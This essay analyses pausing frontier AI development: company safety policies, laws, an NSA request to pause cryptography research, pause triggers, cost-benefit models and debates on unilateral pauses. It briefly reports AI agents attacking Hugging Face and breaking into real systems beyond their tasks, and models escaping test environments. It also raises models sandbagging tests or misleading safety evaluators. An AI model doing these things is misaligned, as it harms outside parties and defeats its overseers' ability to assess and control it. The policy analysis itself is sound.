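| Abilities that count | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
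| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and under a board committee's oversight | Internal governance bodies |
| What must stop | Development and release, but only in two situations | Release at High, and development too at Critical | Release, and sometimes large-scale internal use |
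| If a rival goes ahead | The promise to delay mostly lapses | OpenAI may relax its safeguards | Some measures may depend on other companies adopting them |

In April, Anthropic chose to hold back Claude Mythos Preview because the model was too good at hacking. Anthropic's policy did not require this, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks.

Anthropic has promised to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic is in the lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that case. It will then delay until its own safeguards are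 at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise binds Anthropic if even one careless rival is close behind. This may well be the normal situation, since Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals' models create similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, so requiring their approval is more of a check than requiring only the chief executive's signature.

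The threshold for automated research is also hard to measure. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

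METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic's speed-up corresponds to about 76-fold in this example. No existing measurement can reliably distinguish 76-fold from 81-fold. The confidence interval around METR's benchmark estimate runs from well below a doubling to well above it, so the model could be on either side of the threshold.

Google DeepMind added a lower tier of "tracked" abilities to its safety framework in April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new version, calls it an improvement but says the section on governance is thin. It objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

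### How the promises to pause changed

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did.

Anthropic kept the promise through several revisions, but the tests became less definite. In October 2024, it replaced its prespecified tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also doubled the interval between full assessments to six months. It said fixed tests went out of date and the shorter interval led to rushed work. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of safeguards before its models reached the level below.

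Two months later, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop, arguing that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. Eight days after that, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The argument may have been right, but revising a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion. Even so, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

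In February 2026, Anthropic found it hard to tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI research threshold then in force. Its log of changes to the policy says the model had not, but that ruling this out had required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, on 24 February, the company replaced the whole policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strongest safeguards are among the recommendations for the industry.

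Anthropic says it gave up its unconditional promise to pause because the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. But Anthropic also says that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before it had ever required the company to stop. The promise was valuable mainly because it was meant to hold when competition made it hard to keep. In its defence, Anthropic changed the policy openly and in advance, which is better than keeping the promise until it mattered and then breaking it.

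In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the company delayed its next frontier model in November, although no threshold required it to. Anthropic announced the delay amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates, who were once its closest allies, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of research by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

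OpenAI kept a rule that can stop development but added an exception. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) rated models from Low to Critical and promised to stop developing any that remained Critical after safeguards. The April 2025 version lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report, attributed the change to growing competitive pressure. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the exception narrower than Anthropic's, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

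OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion. The original Critical level covered a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He asked OpenAI's model o3, which recommended restoring the category at least as a subject of research. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credits the company with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

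Despite these changes, most company policies still include conditions for halting development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such conditions for eight of the twelve companies with policies, though this count does not show how strict the conditions are.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. Its full requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, but cannot order it to stop training or withdraw a model.

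At the October median, 400 OpenAI researchers would together spend about a million dollars on AI in a day. A company can also change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. If a law punishes companies for breaking their promises but doesn't set a minimum for what they must promise, they have a reason to promise less.

The policies that receive the most attention also may not be the legally enforceable ones. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, and it kept the internal practices that go beyond those rules in its Preparedness Framework. Breaking one of those additional commitments might have no legal consequence.

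The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is included by default. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, by criteria they set themselves. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

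An order to withdraw a model would halt its sale in Europe but would not stop an American company from training its next model in the United States. The Commission has little power over a model that the company uses only for its own research and never offers in Europe, though such a model may be the one that speeds up AI development most.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. It mentions possible future laws but commits nobody to passing them. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". Mascellino describes its four layers: controls on a model during training and use, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The first layer includes making sure that models do not hack into other systems. The accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, which helps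 explain how Zuckerberg and Huang could sign it alongside Amodei.

On 4 August, the White House and leading companies also agreed on a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials have not published the rules. Outsiders therefore cannot know what finding, if any, would lead the government to object to a release.

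The US government can act forcefully without an AI law. In mid-2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security concerns without defining them, so a company could hardly prepare for such an order. The order restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from training better ones.

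None of these rules gives a government clear power to halt frontier training if a model becomes too dangerous. The laws Amodei and Sanders propose would create that power in the United States.

### A request to pause one field

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and software updates. The NSA wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with the agency. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, but they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

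*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The request came about because the companies reported a discovery and an agency responded, not because a published threshold triggered it. OpenAI's Critical level might cover a model that can break widely used codes, but Anthropic's policy has no equivalent. A list of dangerous abilities can easily omit the next important one, and people who can respond to surprises partly make up for that.

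A pause in one field is much less disruptive than a general one, because work on medicine or ordinary software can continue. It is also harder to define, because the models that find weaknesses in codes also solve other mathematical problems. Researchers would have to avoid certain questions rather than switch off a system, and people outside the two companies could still ask other models those questions.

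The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes a related objection in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This is a strong argument against a long pause, since defenders need to learn which codes are weak before they can replace them. It is a weaker argument against delaying publication of the details, because a delay gives defenders time to replace the weak codes. Security researchers routinely give software makers about 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it in public.

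The NSA also has mixed motives, since it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the agency for offensive cyber operations. If the only work that continued during a pause were overseen by the NSA, the public could be safer, but one government could also gain a private stock of weaknesses to exploit.

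### Abilities, incidents or missing proof

The cryptography case began with a discovery and the Astra case with a test. Rules could instead require a company to pause after an actual incident, or whenever it fails to show that a model is safe. Each trigger can come too late or cause an unnecessary pause, and the record of 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of how often this happens.

Tests of ability gave no useful warning of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, and that rating may have been correct. The main danger was the agents' willingness to attack a company that had nothing to do with their task, and tests of ability do not measure that willingness. Models that recognise tests could also deliberately do badly on them. Tests can also lead a developer to stop a model with a dangerous ability even though its safeguards would have prevented any harm.

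Incidents are better evidence of how models behave, but only if somebody notices them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January, and Anthropic found out in August. Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach three months late. A rule that required a pause after such events would have triggered it long after the danger appeared. The rule would also be useless if nobody could recover from the first serious incident. Its advantage is that it would rarely trigger an unnecessary pause, though an ordinary security mistake can look like the work of a misaligned model at first.

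Requiring proof of safety would have stopped development much earlier. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. If regulators had rejected those safeguards as insufficient proof, the models would not have been released. No known biological catastrophe has followed, so in hindsight that pause looks unnecessary, unless the safeguards prevented such a catastrophe.

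Invented but plausible error rates make the differences easier to see. Suppose that 2 of every 100 new models are truly dangerous:

| Trigger | Dangerous models stopped in time | Harmless models stopped | Dangerous models missed, per 100 models | False alarms, per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ability | 90 percent | 10 percent | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| Incident | 50 percent | 2 percent | 1.0 | 2.0 |
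| Failure to show safety | 99 percent | 70 percent | 0.02 | 68.6 |

Even the fairly accurate test of ability gives about five false alarms for every dangerous model it catches, because dangerous models are rare in this example. If half of all new models were dangerous, the same test would catch nine dangerous models for every false alarm. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore disagree about whether a trigger is too sensitive, even if they accept the same error rates.

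Combining triggers works better than choosing one. If developers have to prove safety only for models that fail the capability test, and the two checks make independent mistakes, false alarms fall from 9.8 to 6.9 per 100 models, while missed dangers rise only from 0.20 to 0.22. Incident reports could then catch some of the models that the test missed. Anthropic recommends roughly this approach for the industry, in which a model that crosses a threshold needs a strong argument for its safety, ideally one that outsiders judge.

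However, these checks may not fail independently. A model that can hide an ability from its testers may also be able to mislead the people who judge its safety. Anthropic warns that AI systems capable of automating research might also do much of the risk assessment, and that developers would have to treat much of the key evidence as suspect.

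## When the reduction in risk outweighs the cost of delay

A trigger that stops many harmless models is a bad trigger only if stopping them costs something. How many false alarms people should accept therefore depends on what a delay costs and how much danger it removes. A simple model can compare the two. Let

- *p* be the chance of disaster if development goes ahead now,
- *d* the amount by which a delay lowers that chance,
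- *c* the share of AI's future value that people lose for each year of delay, and
- *T* the length of the delay in years.

If success counts as 1 and disaster as 0, going ahead now is worth 1 − *p* on average. Delay is better when

(1 − *p* + *d*) × (1 − *c*)^*T* > 1 − *p*

With *p* = 10 percent, *c* = 1 percent and *T* = 2, the delay has to lower the risk by about 1.8 percentage points, from 10 percent to 8.2. These numbers are only illustrative. Changing one input at a time gives:

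| Change | Reduction in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| *p* = 50 percent | 1.0 |
| *p* = 1 percent | 2.0, which is more than the whole risk |
| *c* = 0.1 percent | 0.2 |
| *c* = 3 percent | 5.7 |
| *T* = 6 months | 0.5 |
| *T* = 10 years | 9.5 |

The required reduction rises almost in proportion to *c* and *T* but depends much less on *p*. However, *p* limits how long a delay can be worthwhile, because a delay cannot remove more risk than there is. If *p* is 10 percent and *c* is 1 percent, a delay of more than about ten and a half years is not worthwhile even if it makes AI perfectly safe.

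### What a year of delay costs

The most obvious cost of delay is the deaths that better medicine might have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), which comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population. If safe superintelligence would end disease and ageing as soon as it arrived, and only people alive today mattered, *c* would be roughly 0.75 percent. It would be lower if new treatments still needed years of trials, or if narrower AI systems could find many of them during a pause.

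A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also happen while people wait for an AI system that might have helped prevent it. If such disasters have a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, and safe superintelligence would remove that danger, this adds about 0.1 percentage points to *c*.

Counting future generations makes *c* much smaller. If humanity could flourish for another million years, a two-year delay would lose two millionths of that time, so lowering the risk by about 0.0002 percentage points would justify it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

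Other existential risks make such long delays less attractive, because a catastrophe during the wait would also destroy the future. If those risks total 0.1 percent a year, a two-year delay would again have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder (2021) compared these two kinds of danger in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

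Some people reject the argument from future generations altogether because it treats people alive today as replaceable and assumes that a civilisation that began after a very long delay would be as valuable as one that started sooner. *Why I Reject the Longtermist Argument Against Accelerating* disputes the idea that the possibility of extinction puts AI beyond ordinary policy analysis.

### Bostrom on the best time to launch

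In his 2026 paper, Bostrom leaves future generations out and asks what would be best for people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If the only choice is between now and never, launching is better when

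(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

People can also wait, so Bostrom then supposes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on LessWrong includes these best waiting times:

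| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk of 5 percent | Initial risk of 20 percent | Initial risk of 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10 percent | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves little when safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. Some of the answers can change with small changes in the assumptions. For an initial risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, valuing each future year 3 percent less than the one before changes the advice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the advice is again to launch at once.

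Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build the first system powerful enough to matter, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore recommends building that system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei similarly says that today's models finally give researchers something worth studying.

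Bostrom's short waits partly result from how he models death. He turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. But most people die late in life, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a current rate of only 0.75 percent. His formula for the best wait is

*t* = ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)] / *r*

where *m* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *n* is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate of safety progress. For an initial risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, replacing 2.5 percent with 0.75 percent lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. It also lowers the smallest risk that justifies any wait from about 19 percent to 6. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, so 11 years is somewhat too long, but Bostrom's assumption clearly makes waiting look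 more expensive than it is.

The advice to pause late also depends on a finished system being safe to study. In Bostrom's model, a catastrophe can happen only at launch. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A much more capable system might cause a catastrophe during the pause, while people were studying it.

In *Full Speed Ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future people and counts people's well-being rather than what they want. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also points out that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. The question of consent is a problem for the comparison with surgery, because a patient can refuse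 an operation.

Other critics think the arithmetic leads to unacceptable conclusions. Bostrom notes that *p* could stand for the expected share of people who die, rather than the chance that everyone does. On that reading, the now-or-never rule would justify killing almost 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. A commenter on LessWrong added that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality.

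Bostrom replied that he considers the interests of existing people only one part of ethics, but one that deserves its own analysis. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means the paper's analysis is not enough for a government to decide when to launch. Someone who gives future generations even modest weight should usually wait longer than the table suggests.

### Jones on growth and extinction

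In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. Suppose that each year of using AI permanently raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. That risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. If the risk is 2 percent, the equivalent loss is 12 percent, and people should stop using AI at once.

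Even at a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, people should stop eventually, because extra consumption matters less as they get richer while their lives become more valuable. How soon depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, Jones finds it best to continue for 40 years, by which time consumption would have risen 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, as many economists assume, it is best to stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

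Jones then asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking. On the more cautious of these two assumptions:

| What AI would bring | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Growth of 10 percent a year | 4.9 percent |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1 percent |
| Growth of 10 percent a year and half the death rate | 29 percent |

Whether a pause is worth the delay depends a great deal on whether AI would cure diseases and so lengthen lives. It depends little on whether AI would make people rich, even without limit, because people can get only so much satisfaction from consuming more.

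In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI brings only unlimited consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because all the later generations would live longer too. This is consistent with the earlier argument that people who care about the future should accept long delays, because Jones compares using AI with never using it. A society that only delays AI can still give later generations those longer lives.

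Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better if safety research can lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses and later corrected a coding error. In the corrected version, pausing is best in some cases. Jones also concedes that his model treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

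Spending on safety might reduce the risk without a delay. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of national income each year. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. If safety spending works well, *d* should include only the further reduction that a delay would bring.

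### How likely people think a disaster is

The best-known estimates of *p* come from a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues in late 2023. Jones reports that the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. In a 2022 tournament, specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, answered a similar question. Company leaders have mostly given their figures in interviews.

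| Who and when | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5 percent, mean 16 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | People's inability to control future AI causes the same outcome | Median 10 percent, mean 19 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.4 percent |
| AI specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3 percent |
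| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25 percent |

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, put the chance of doom below 1 percent, according to a post listed in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

The answers to two questions in the 2023 survey show how unstable such estimates are. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the risk from it cannot exceed the total risk from AI. Yet the median answer to the question about loss of control was twice as high as the median answer to the broader question. The superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad much later than it did. This gives some reason to think their 0.4 percent estimate for extinction is too low, though that risk also depends on much besides the speed of AI progress.

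These estimates also don't quite measure the *p* in the model, which is the risk if development goes ahead now. A researcher may say 5 percent partly because they expect governments to step in before things go wrong.

Still, the estimates differ enough to change the decision. If *c* is 1 percent, someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure should reject any delay longer than about four and a half months, even one that removes all the risk. Someone who accepts the specialists' 3 percent could support such a delay for up to three years.

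### How much a delay would lower the risk

None of these surveys includes a question about *d*, which is harder to estimate because it is the difference between two futures, only one of which will happen. The size of *d* depends on what researchers do with the extra time, whether their results still apply to later models, and whether anyone else keeps building during the pause. Even after a successful pause, nobody could be sure that development without one would have ended badly.

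How much a delay would lower the risk (*d*) matters more than how large the risk is (*p*). A delay that would not lower the risk at all is a mistake whether *p* is 1 percent or 90 percent. In the opening example, safety research that removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year would lower the total by 1.9 percentage points in two years, just enough to justify the delay. At 5 percent a year, the reduction would be only 1.0 points, which is not enough. Nobody knows the true rate well enough to say which of the two figures is closer.

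There is some evidence that developers can fix particular faults quickly. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, reached outside its test environment far less often than Mythos 5 did. However, *d* depends on the failures that could cause a disaster, and tests may miss those.

A delay can also be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes the danger of each new step in capability from the danger of living with existing systems. A pause stops only the first. Criminals, for example, could keep using current models for cyberattacks. Another month of delay is worthwhile only if what researchers learn in it reduces the risk of later development by more than the risk existing systems pose during that month. A pause therefore needs a research programme, because without such learning it only prolongs exposure to existing systems, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of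 Frontier AI* (2026) shows.

### Stockpiled compute

A pause could even make *d* negative. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving while developers may not train new models, progress could be explosive once the pause ends. A two-year pause could leave developers with 11 times as much compute, and they could then skip several generations of models that people would otherwise have had time to study and get used to. If safety research during the pause lowered the risk by 3 points but skipping those generations added 2, the net reduction would be 1 point, less than the 1.8 needed.

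This objection is serious, but the jump would probably take developers no further than they would have got without the pause, so dangerous models would not arrive earlier. People would, however, lose valuable experience of living with weaker models. Much of what researchers know about how groups of agents misbehave comes from this year's incidents. Safety research during the pause could make up for only some of that loss, because researchers can't study the failures of models that haven't been built.

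The stockpile would also be smaller if companies bought fewer chips while they could not use them to train bigger models. But they might buy more if they expected the pause to end on a fixed date, since whoever had the most chips that day would have an advantage. Algorithmic progress is harder to limit, which is why MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as training.

Governments could spread out the jump in compute by raising the limit on training runs in steps. If the limit doubled every three months, developers would need about 10 months to reach an 11-fold increase. Those months would add to the cost of the delay, but much less than extending a full pause by the same time, because developers would keep releasing new models.

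## Whether a pause by one company helps

A company can pause only its own work, so how much its pause lowers the risk depends partly on who else keeps building in the meantime. In the autumn of 2026, several writers who take existential risk seriously publicly debated whether a careful company should pause anyway.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander calls the idea SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", and rejects it in *Against SURA*, a post on LessWrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's account of what its supporters want from anyone who considers alignment a serious problem:

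- Companies should stop development even if they expect their rivals to carry on.
- Employees should quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect others, such as China, to continue.

Alexander objects that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race goes on regardless. He would rather work for a global pause, which he calls Plan A, while preparing for Plan C in case nobody agrees to one. Under Plan C, safety-minded companies build up a lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and use the time their joint lead gives them to work on alignment. They release the result just before less careful companies catch up.

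Plan A needs public concern, informed politicians and ways to verify a pause, while Plan C needs companies whose staff care about alignment. If everyone at Anthropic who worries about AI resigns, the people still there at the critical moment may not want to pause. Alexander considers this a serious loss because he thinks Plan A will probably fail, and he argues that SURA makes even Plan A less likely.

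Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, also argues on economic grounds that only companies with a lead and some market power can afford monitoring and delays. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the others would catch up and the closer race would push companies towards riskier choices. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause now would waste the lead. This advice depends on the three-year figure, and Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, puts superintelligence about a year away. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

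### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move the staff to alignment and product work. If the pause did not lead others to pause, the company would resume training. It could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition to suit everyone, and adapt the definition as others joined.

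This answers Alexander's main complaint, because the plan covers what happens if the race continues. It also keeps safety-minded staff inside the company, which Plan C depends on. The company would lose part of its lead, but setting a date for deciding whether to resume would limit the loss. Similarly, Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to reach a deal with China, and resume only if the talks fail.

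Irving argues that it is no easier for a company to promise that it will pause once its rivals do, because such a promise requires it to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will react, which companies seldom do. In August, for example, OpenAI restricted work on Astra but shifted most of the computing power to other models. A rival that had promised to match any pause would have had to decide whether this counted as one.

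### Mowshowitz's defence of quitting

Mowshowitz is closer to SURA. He thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He accepts that Plan A will probably fail, that much of the remaining hope lies in Plan C, and that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone followed it. But most people won't follow it, so he considers the effect of a few more resignations or calls to stop. He is unsure, but expects the reasonable ones to help on balance, even with Plan C.

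He also argues that people who leave a major AI company and raise the alarm clearly have an effect. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew attention. Within days, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, but he gave other reasons, and nobody has shown that the resignation influenced him. Evan Hubinger's warning also made headlines, and he did not resign. Some employees can therefore raise awareness without quitting, as long as their employer tolerates it.

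### Whether Plan C becomes an arms race

Buterin worries about several companies adopting Plan C at once. As EconoTimes summarises his argument, each could see the others' faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, even if all of them claimed to be protecting the public. The pressure to stay ahead would make the companies more secretive and lead each to trust fewer people. The eventual leader would then need the cooperation of companies that had spent years trying to beat it.

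Buterin supports this with one of Alexander's principles. In a post from the 2010s, Alexander recommended "asymmetric" weapons such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, over violence and rhetoric, which work equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks racing ahead is not asymmetric, because any company that believes it is the responsible one can do it.

The history of the industry supports Buterin. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped start OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop AI safely. Several OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over safety. Musk started another company in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative. Each new company added a competitor. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first. But OpenAI decides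 which projects qualify, and it has not stopped competing with Anthropic.

Alexander's reply appears in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree on a pause, but argues that in that case nobody should press the better side to "unilaterally surrender". He opposes war but would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms, and he wants nuclear disarmament but would not ask one country to disarm while its enemies kept their weapons.

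Ben Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. If the government defeated the cartels, it would hardly reward the militia. In another, a competitor is building a doomsday device, and a safety company starts building its own because its staff are more upstanding.

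Alexander's examples leave out the danger that the better side creates. Ukraine's army does not risk accidentally destroying Ukraine, but a careful AI company might accidentally destroy everyone. Pace's Mexican example is flawed for a different reason. It takes the viewpoint of a government strong enough to stop both groups, while a company deciding whether to pause cannot stop its rivals.

### A game with two companies

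A small game makes the disagreement more precise. Two equally strong companies each choose whether to pause or race. The market is worth 100, and they split it evenly if they make the same choice. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. The chance of a disaster that destroys everything is zero if both pause, 10 percent if one races and 16 percent if both do. The head of each company also places a value *V* on avoiding disaster, apart from any profit. Each company's payoff is then

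(1 − chance of disaster) × (*V* + its share of the market)

If the companies care only about profit, *V* is zero. The table gives A's payoff first:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 50, 50 | 9, 81 |
| A races | 81, 9 | 42, 42 |

Whatever company B does, company A gets more by racing. It gets 81 instead of 50 if B pauses, and 42 instead of 9 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 42 each, although each would have got 50 if both had paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

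Now suppose each company head values avoiding disaster at four times the whole market, so that *V* is 400:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 450, 450 | 369, 441 |
| A races | 441, 369 | 378, 378 |

Each company now does best by copying the other, and will pause if it thinks the other is more likely than not to pause. Weinberg (2026), in *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*, describes a report that assumes that national leaders, similarly, would prefer to pause if confident that others were pausing or that they would detect cheating reasonably soon.

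With these risks, a company races whatever its rival does if *V* is below 310, and pauses whatever its rival does if *V* is above 550. Between those values, it pauses only if it expects its rival to pause too. SURA therefore makes sense for someone who cares enough about survival, but only because, in this example, one racing company is less dangerous than two. Alexander and Decker doubt that one is less dangerous. If the careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the risk might stay at 16 percent, and pausing alone would then be a mistake however large *V* is.

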